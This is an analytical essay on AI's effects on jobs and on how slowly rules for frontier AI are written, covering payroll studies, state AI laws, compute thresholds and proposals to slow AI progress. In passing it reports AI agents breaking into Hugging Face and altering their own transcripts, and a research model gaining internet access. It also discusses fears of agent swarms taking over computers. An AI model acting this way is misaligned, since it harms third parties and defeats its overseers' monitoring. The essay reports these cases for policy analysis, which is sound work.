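Many jobs contain a task that AI does not speed up, often checking, and that task can limit how much faster the whole job gets done. *Fragments* (2026), a post on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, quotes Christian Catalini's argument that AI has made it much cheaper to generate things but not much cheaper to verify them. Catalini thinks the boundary of automation used to separate routine from non-routine work, and now increasingly separates work people can measure from work they can't. On that view, an estimate that AI can feasibly do 40% of tasks may be far too high if it includes drafts that nobody has time to check.

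The human work needed for checking can also fall, as it did when the company in He and colleagues' study automated part of its code review. A bottleneck can therefore limit output for some time and then ease quickly.

Liability slows adoption where mistakes are rare but expensive. Suppose an agent saves a firm $30 on every contract it drafts but makes a $500,000 error once in 10,000 contracts. The errors cost $50 per contract on average, so the firm is better off without the agent. If the error rate halves, the cost falls to $25 and the agent is worth using. An insurer that offered to cover the errors for $25 a contract could persuade hundreds of cautious firms to start using the agent within the same year.

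Licensing protects some workers more than others. A law may require a qualified engineer to sign a bridge design, even if a model could draw it well. The engineer can still use AI for most of the drawings, so the law protects the engineer's job but does little for the junior staff who used to prepare them. Licences also make it harder for people to leave shrinking occupations. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification, and only one in seven of the workers who need to move could do so with little or no retraining.

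Integration may be the largest constraint in big organisations. Executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively tell Mollick that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year. If ten three-person teams in a company of 10,000 became a hundred times more productive, those 30 people would do the work of 3,000, and the company's output would rise by almost 30%. Mollick reports internal conflict instead of a company-wide boom. The executives may be exaggerating, since even the heaviest users in He and colleagues' study only tripled their output. Or the teams may be finishing work faster than the legal, marketing and sales departments can handle it. Mollick favours the second explanation and notes that AI companies have designed their products mainly for individuals.

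### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment data can show whether take-up has already produced a shock. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll processor ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

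They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%.

The results for workers aged 22 to 25 were much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace:

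1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 0.19

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not let more of them go.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that AI put 19% of these young people out of work. Someone who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers employment in the more exposed jobs and raises it in the less exposed ones, so the gap can widen even if everyone finds work. Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was about 2% below its November 2022 level, but employment had grown in every older group and was up 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

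The gap has widened at a fairly steady pace. It reached 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT came out, an average of 5.6 points a year. Over the next 11 months it grew by another 4 points, or about 4.4 a year. Models improved enormously over that time and coding agents became common, but the gap apparently did not grow faster, as it should have if people had rapidly started using capability that had gone unused. However, young workers' jobs may respond to new models with a delay of more than a year.

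Several findings suggest that AI caused part of the gap. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for remote work and exposure to interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

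Other findings weaken the case. Some of the divergence between exposed and less exposed jobs began before ChatGPT, although the exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Critics objected to the study as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Its early headline figures adjusted for each firm's overall hiring. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the latest version, reports that such estimates still point the same way but depend more on the choice of method than before. The researchers now emphasise the simpler comparison and call the results descriptive.

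The gap also shrinks when the researchers adjust for education, but this is hard to interpret. Jobs exposed to AI tend to need degrees, so the gap may partly reflect a weak market for graduates in general. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, thinks the supply of young graduates is growing faster than the number of jobs that need a degree, according to BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*. But language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that degrees teach. If AI reduces demand for graduates for that reason, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

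### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and the non-profit RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if pre-pandemic trends had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place" rather than losing jobs, which agrees with the payroll study.

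The estimate extends job growth from 2005 to 2019 to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, a shortfall of roughly 4.5%. The shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. If growth would have slowed by 0.3 percentage points a year after 2019 even without AI, perhaps because the population is ageing, the projection would be nearly 700,000 jobs lower, which would remove almost half of the shortfall.

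The timing also weighs against AI as the only cause. April 2023 was one month after OpenAI released GPT-4, a model with a time horizon of under four minutes, so any decline in the following year probably had other causes. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic-era hiring may have contributed. The subtitle of their report, which the Burning Glass Institute lists as *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, says less cautiously that AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers.

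A decline in entry-level job postings fits that claim better than the total number of postings does. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of postings in those industries, their share would have fallen noticeably but not drastically, to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

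Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded RAISE US to help workers move into new careers, with more than $500 million to spend (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. A group with this purpose would probably not publish a report that found nothing to worry about, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

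White-collar employment fell in this report, while employment in the most exposed occupations rose in the payroll study. The difference probably comes from the samples. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included only firms that were present throughout the period, and employment at such firms grew faster than in the country as a whole. Their sample also contains few firms with under ten employees. "White-collar" and "most exposed to AI" are also different categories.

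### Little effect on jobs, more on pay

Some studies detect no effect on the number of jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They measured exposure by what people used Claude for, and checked whether employment and wage trends in heavy-use occupations changed after 2023 relative to the rest. They found no detectable change in employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and there was no significant effect for top earners.

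Edlich and Slok put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. This suggests they mean that pay is several percent lower than it would have been, not just that raises are slightly smaller.

A fall in employment among an occupation's youngest workers can be hard to see in its total employment. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation and their number falls by 11%, total employment falls by 0.9%. Normal year-to-year variation could obscure a drop of that size. The lack of a detectable effect on total employment is therefore compatible with the payroll study's results for young workers.

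The two studies disagree more clearly about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had so far adjusted employment rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. Lower bonuses could explain some of the difference, but low-paid workers, who lost the most in the Apollo study, seldom get large ones. Hiring fewer young people doesn't explain it, because they earn less than average, so the occupation's average wage would rise. It isn't yet clear whether AI has reduced anyone's pay.

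For premise 3, it matters which of these effects a shock involves. AI can take over some of a worker's tasks within weeks of a new tool arriving, without reducing the worker's income. A fall in hiring mostly hurts people who don't yet have a job, and they may not appear in layoff figures or qualify for unemployment insurance. Lower pay affects people who still have jobs and could go unnoticed for longer, since nobody tells them that their raise would have been larger. A ministry that tracks only the unemployment rate could miss all three effects.

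### Expectations can move first

Employers can stop hiring before AI does any of the work. Levanon says some employers already see no reason to train a graduate for a job they expect AI to take over soon. If a trainee costs a firm $30,000 more than she produces in her first year and earns it $15,000 a year after that, the firm breaks even after three years. A manager who expects AI to do the job within two years would therefore expect to lose money by hiring her, even if the firm uses no AI today and the manager turns out to be wrong.

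This weakens the argument that slow adoption acts as a buffer. The take-up model shows no change yet, because the automated share is still 5%. The clerk who already checks leases has her four years, but an applicant for the same job may have none. The entry-level decline could therefore be partly a response to what employers expect future models to do, and that response can spread as fast as the expectation does.

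Workers also change their plans, as a survey of young mathematicians found in October 2026. Three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had planned to survey students in their own department and write to its leaders about AI, but the questionnaire spread. They received 268 anonymous responses from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% said their probability of continuing in academic mathematics had gone down "over the last couple of months", while 9% said it had gone up. Most respondents (76%) expected AI to make permanent academic jobs harder to get, while 7% expected it to make them easier to get. The survey also found that 77% felt less motivated to do research.

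The answers describe a change of mind over roughly three months, from mid-July to early October. Nearly all came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and all came in before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Universities fill most academic posts in mathematics once a year, so actual employment could have changed little over those months.

The survey does not show how many people will leave, because it counts a student whose estimated chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% the same as one who has already applied for a job at a bank. People also passed the questionnaire to one another, so those who were worried about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Even a true share of 50% would still be a rapid shift in a profession where training takes many years.

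Mathematics may be unusual because proofs are easier to check than most work, so young mathematicians could see clearly what the new models could do. Their careers also depend on publishing original results, which the models had learned to produce. Etingof and Gerovitch think the profession can adapt by judging candidates more on talks, discussion and oral examinations and less on papers. If departments make that change soon, some of the students who now expect to leave may stay.

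Expectations can recover much faster than trained people can be replaced. The Global Governance Institute's commentary warns of a "seniority trap", in which firms that hire no juniors today run out of experts later. A student who decides in 2026 against a five-year mathematics doctorate will not be entering the job market with one in 2031, even if interpreting AI's proofs turns out by then to require more mathematicians.

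## Why rules come late and sometimes all at once

Young mathematicians revised their career plans over a single summer, but laws take longer. California's law on advanced AI took almost a year to go from introduction to taking effect, and New York's will have taken 21 months. Premise 4 of the overhang argument holds that rules and safety nets adapt more slowly than people start using AI's unused abilities, and the pace of legislation mostly supports it. But several times in 2026, companies and government agencies changed course within weeks of learning what a model could do, usually without a new law.

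### Acting early or acting late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". For example, a town in 1910 could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but few people foresaw the traffic. By 1960 the traffic was obvious, but the town's shops and suburbs depended on it.

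Writers on law describe a related "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the rules for it. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer names three causes in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). Inventors keep combining existing technologies into new ones, people quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, and governments have become less able to adapt. The two problems need different remedies, because a legislature that could pass a law in a day would solve the pacing problem but might still regulate the wrong thing.

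Waiting may not supply the missing knowledge either. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than Collingridge's contrast between early and late, and cites other scholars who put uncertainty at its centre. Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, but Genus and Stirling complain that people constantly cite the dilemma and ignore the remedies.

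In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. But he also defended the decision not to seek stricter rules in 2023 and 2024. It was already clear then that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but much less clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic had seen the same problem in its own safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, a company is likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter while missing some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite such a list in a few weeks, much faster than a legislature can usually amend a statute.

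Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose what they were doing, so that legislators could write stricter rules once the risks were clearer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" and describes California's law as a way to produce the evidence. By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence. He proposed requiring tests by outsiders and letting the government block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He also worried that even the friendlier policymakers were at least a year behind the technology.

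### From proposal to legal force

The main laws on frontier models have taken between one and five years to produce enforceable duties:

| Law | Proposed | Became law | Duties on developers of the largest models | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | First review of its definitions, due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 27 March 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | First official report, from January 2028 |
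| Illinois's SB 315 | Early 2026 at the latest | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | Mid-2024 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Duties for high-risk uses, in December 2027 and August 2028 |

California's figure understates how long the state took. According to the encyclopedia article *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, state senator Scott Wiener had already sponsored a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Counting from that bill, California took almost two years to enact a weaker law.

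New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor negotiated changes that became law only the following March, and developers got another nine months to prepare. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that text from California's law replaced much of the original. Illinois followed with a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

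GPT-5 was a leading model when Newsom signed SB 53. By November 2026, a month before New York's law was due to take effect, the best models could finish tasks roughly 17 times as long as those GPT-5 could.

The European case partly supports the argument for delay. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators added specific rules for general-purpose models only during the negotiations. A faster legislature would have passed a law that missed the most important development. But the delays have continued since the Act was adopted. Riegler and colleagues note that the EU has now postponed the duties for high-risk uses. For uses such as screening job applicants, the start date has moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties will start in August 2028, more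 than seven years after the proposal.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Most measures in the third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

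Premise 4, however, compares rules with adoption rather than with model capabilities. If AI's largest effects on jobs take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a law that takes 21 months will arrive in plenty of time. Computer security is different, because an attacker who gets a better tool doesn't need to retrain staff or wait for next year's budget.

Safety nets can also avoid part of Collingridge's dilemma if legislators define them by the harm rather than its cause. Amodei suggests wage insurance, which covers the difference in salary when workers have to take a lower-paid job. It could pay out whether a worker lost the old job to AI, imports or a recession, so legislators could pass it without knowing which occupations AI will affect. They would still have to pass it before the losses came.

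### A threshold that misses the models

Some rules are out of date in a less obvious way, because they identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them, which no longer works. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, almost word for word.

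On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less training computation than the threshold in California's law. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation had typically been too high. Under the statute, the law may still cover Anthropic.

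Many of the duties fall on a "frontier developer", and a company becomes one by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. Anthropic's smaller models would not release it from the law if even one larger model qualified. "Most" leaves room for that. A commenter on backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, used more than 10^26. But several of the duties apply only to the frontier models themselves:

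| Duty in SB 53 | Does it cover a smaller model from the same company? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | The company needs one, but it has to apply only to frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a model | No |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Encouraged, but not required |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | No |
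| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes, for any foundation model |

Anthropic probably remains covered while many of its models are exempt from the most useful duties. A developer that trained all its models below the threshold would have none of these duties. Anthropic publishes long safety documents for models of every size, and the legal gap would matter more for a company that preferred not to publish them.

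Even this conclusion depends on how the operations are counted. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the model is below the 10^26 threshold when it is released. If the company uses another 2 × 10^25 six months later to improve the same model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the improved version is a frontier model, although no single stage reached the threshold. backslashN reports a clarification that Kaplan's figure includes post-training, but not whether it adds up successive versions.

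Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates a larger uncertainty. A developer might spend 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model and then 5 × 10^25 on a small one that learns from it. Neither statute explicitly adds the large model's computation to the small one's. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes an earlier version of New York's law that also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. New York dropped that clause when it adopted California's definition.

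As training methods improve, a fixed threshold also exempts increasingly capable models. If better methods triple what developers get from each operation every year, a model trained just below the limit in January 2027 would be about as capable as one trained with 4 × 10^26 operations when Newsom signed the law 15 months earlier. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass them.

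The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. He said it was about 100 times below the 10^27 of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's statement four days later weakened that comparison, since a Claude model just under California's limit would have used only about ten times the proposed threshold. Legislators can also exempt small firms directly. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December, has a threshold of 10^25 but applies only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026).

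Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but a developer can estimate its training computation before it starts, while it has to train a model and test it well to learn its abilities. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Under SB 53, reviewers are to favour definitions that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify. Computation is easier to apply in advance, but it is harder to verify than it looks, since outsiders had apparently been overestimating Anthropic's computation until Kaplan corrected them.

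### When policy moves within weeks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company had discovered this before the public could use the model, and gave access only to selected partners. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed the ability in its own tests. In those tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

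Governments then moved quickly. By June, Amodei was calling Mythos Preview proof that AI had become a strategically important tool, and the Trump administration had issued an executive order that gave government a somewhat larger role. The export-control directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came the same month. Riegler and colleagues report that the government lifted the directive after government researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had to accept conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. All of this took 12 weeks from the April announcement.

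*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself disclosed its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, and that Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents days later. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. On 21 August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. METR published its investigation on 26 August.

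California's law, SB 53, had played no part in the disclosure. State officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over the model is a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This provision might have applied, because OpenAI's agents had altered some of their own transcripts. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible Assembly committee, considers it unclear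 whether it did.

This gap came from a choice during drafting. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The case also tests the claim that early rules aim at the wrong risk. SB 53 listed cyberattacks that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk ten months before one appeared, but its definition of an incident was too narrow to include that first example. This is a serious flaw in a law meant to collect evidence, because near misses are the evidence regulators most need before anyone is hurt.

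OpenAI's next pause was broader. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A company that needs a new place for a safeguard can evidently find one in 11 days, at least if it is willing to stop work.

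The cryptography findings came to public attention in early December. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their models had helped find in cryptography, which protects bank payments and private messages. The details and the date of discovery are not public. According to a summary on Digg of reporting by The New York Times, the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping develop new attacks.

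The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also wanted careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If that is right, a pause protects the public only if defenders replace weak systems before others find the same weaknesses.

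### Whether the responses were good enough

The responses in these cases were fast, and some probably protected people. Software makers learned about Mythos Preview before most attackers could use anything like it, and the government learned about the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did. These are exceptions to premise 4.

Institutions depended heavily on what the developers chose to do, though. Anthropic decided on its own to restrict Mythos Preview, and OpenAI decided to reveal the Hugging Face break-in and to stop training in September. Another company could have kept quiet about a similar incident without breaking California's law. The June directive was compulsory, but it suspended whole models over a disputed finding about one way of using them. It left no general rule for the next case, only conditions agreed with a single company. Nothing terrible happened and several institutions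 learned something, so in that sense they responded adequately, but this doesn't show that they would cope with a developer that had reasons to hide a problem.

California lawmakers introduced 21 AI bills on the first day of their new session in December, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). They ranged from a moratorium on data centres to a proposal to classify certain AI agents as weapons of mass destruction. Bauer-Kahan's bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to disclose incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. Newsom's administration now recommends a "kill switch" and baseline safety standards, both of which were in the bill he vetoed in 2024. He maintains that the veto was right at the time. Wiener, who wrote that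 bill, says the risks have become much more tangible since.

A burst of bills after long inaction can produce narrow rules, because legislators tend to write for the incident they have just seen. OpenAI's proposed amendment would cover conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its "confidential information". That describes the Hugging Face break-in well. But it might not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any patient records, and it would not cover one that emptied a bank account it already had permission to use. A broader definition would cover both, but it would also bring in many trivial reports for a small state office to sort through.

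### Releases that nobody can take back

The government could suspend and restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because they ran on computers under Anthropic's control. Some developers instead publish a model's weights (its parameters), so anyone can download and run it. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model, build their own harness around it and remove its safeguards. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can delete its own copy but can't retrieve everyone else's.

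A quick response is less useful once a model's weights are public. Suppose criminals use a model for a new kind of fraud that costs banks $5 million a month, and the authorities need six months to notice and act. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can then block the fraud, and the total loss is $30 million. If the weights are public, the fraud continues until the banks improve their defences. If that takes three years, the loss is $180 million. Cutting the authorities' delay to one month would reduce the $30 million loss to $5 million, but the $180 million loss would stay the same unless the banks also started sooner.

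So the argument that delay can be wise is much weaker for open weights, because it assumes that people can correct a mistake once they understand it. Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable decisions counts against publishing a model whose abilities nobody has tested well. The earlier experiments on elicitation showed that a developer's tests at release can miss what users will get the same weights to do a few months later.

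Collingridge's other advice partly favours open weights. He thought that a society depending on a few very large suppliers has fewer options than one with many small ones. When every customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access overnight in June, a hospital running its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected. Independent researchers can also examine an open model's activations without the developer's permission. These are good reasons to publish weights when the model's abilities are ordinary or defenders have already prepared for them, but weak reasons to publish a model that might match Mythos Preview at breaking into computers before the flaws it can find are fixed.

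Closed models give institutions some time to prepare, because an ability that appears first in a restricted model may take a while to reach an open one. If an open model matched Mythos Preview 12 months after its announcement, software makers would have until April 2027 to fix the flaws. A power to shut down hosted models would be of little use after that date. California's computation threshold might not cover the open model either, because developers who follow the frontier can often train with less computation. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies and models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Even if a model is above the threshold, its developer may publish the required safety report at the same time as the weights, leaving the state no time to read it before the first downloads.

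## Whether to slow the models or speed up the institutions

A state that receives a developer's safety report on the day the model's weights are released has no time to read it before the release. The developer could wait longer, or the state could learn to read faster. In the earlier formula for outdated information, 2^(*t*/*d*), where *t* is the institution's delay and *d* is the time capability takes to double, halving *t* has the same effect as doubling *d*. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, an institution with an 18-month delay underestimates it by a factor of 32. Slowing the doubling to 7.2 months or cutting the delay to nine months reduces that factor to about 6, and doing both reduces it to 2.4.

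Slowing the models requires nearly every leading developer to cooperate, and it postpones AI's benefits along with its risks. Speeding up institutions needs less outside cooperation. A labour ministry, for example, can produce its own statistics faster without asking anyone. OpenAI has promoted a third remedy, getting more people to use the tools that already exist.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

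In a September 2026 essay, Amodei made the case for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use AI.

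His argument assumes that without a slowdown, the danger would arrive before the safeguards. He fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that estimate is right, halving the pace would postpone the danger by six to 12 months, which is at best the low end of the delay he wants. The argument also assumes that today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn from them, and that companies would spend the extra time on safety.

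Pacing means slowing AI progress without stopping it. In his November essay, Amodei calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing and has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". That rate is a slowdown only if progress would otherwise be faster still. Suppose the doubling time were about to fall from 3.6 months to one month, and pacing held it at two. An institution with an 18-month delay would then underestimate capability by a factor of about 500, compared with 32 today. Pacing of this kind would prevent an even larger gap, but institutions would still fall further behind unless they also sped up.

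The September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, so that outsiders could verify any later promise. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could check that the other was complying.

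By November, Amodei wanted legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what it would require:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, among others. The government could block a release or even internal training and use.
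- Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without people. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities grow across the whole industry.

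Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models, and it has delayed its next training run from November to January to work on security and alignment. If a company finished a new model every 90 days, adding a 14-day wait would reduce its rate of new models by about 13%, and probably by less, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. The main benefit of the wait may be that it gives researchers two weeks to find a flaw in the new model before it helps develop the next one.

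Amodei acknowledges that a voluntary slowdown can fail because of a single company. A national law would solve that problem within one country, but Chinese developers could still keep going. Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with tighter export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres, and better protection of model weights and research secrets. These measures make a voluntary or national slowdown easier to defend, but they may make an international one harder, because China would have to coordinate on safety with a government that was trying to hold back its AI industry. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, and not very optimistic about either. It adds that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

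### A speed limit based on perplexity

Any speed limit needs a measure of speed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of text, and that other methods mainly harness the resulting intelligence. He therefore wants developers to compare how well their models predict text they have not seen. For each token in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Then:

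Loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

Perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next. Its average loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens, and better models have lower perplexity.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a policy based on this measure in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate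 safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity has an advantage over the computation thresholds in current laws because it reflects how good a model is even when a better method has reduced the computation needed to train it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes this point in a personal capacity. Developers can also measure perplexity before they spend months on post-training, and a limit is easiest to obey at that stage.

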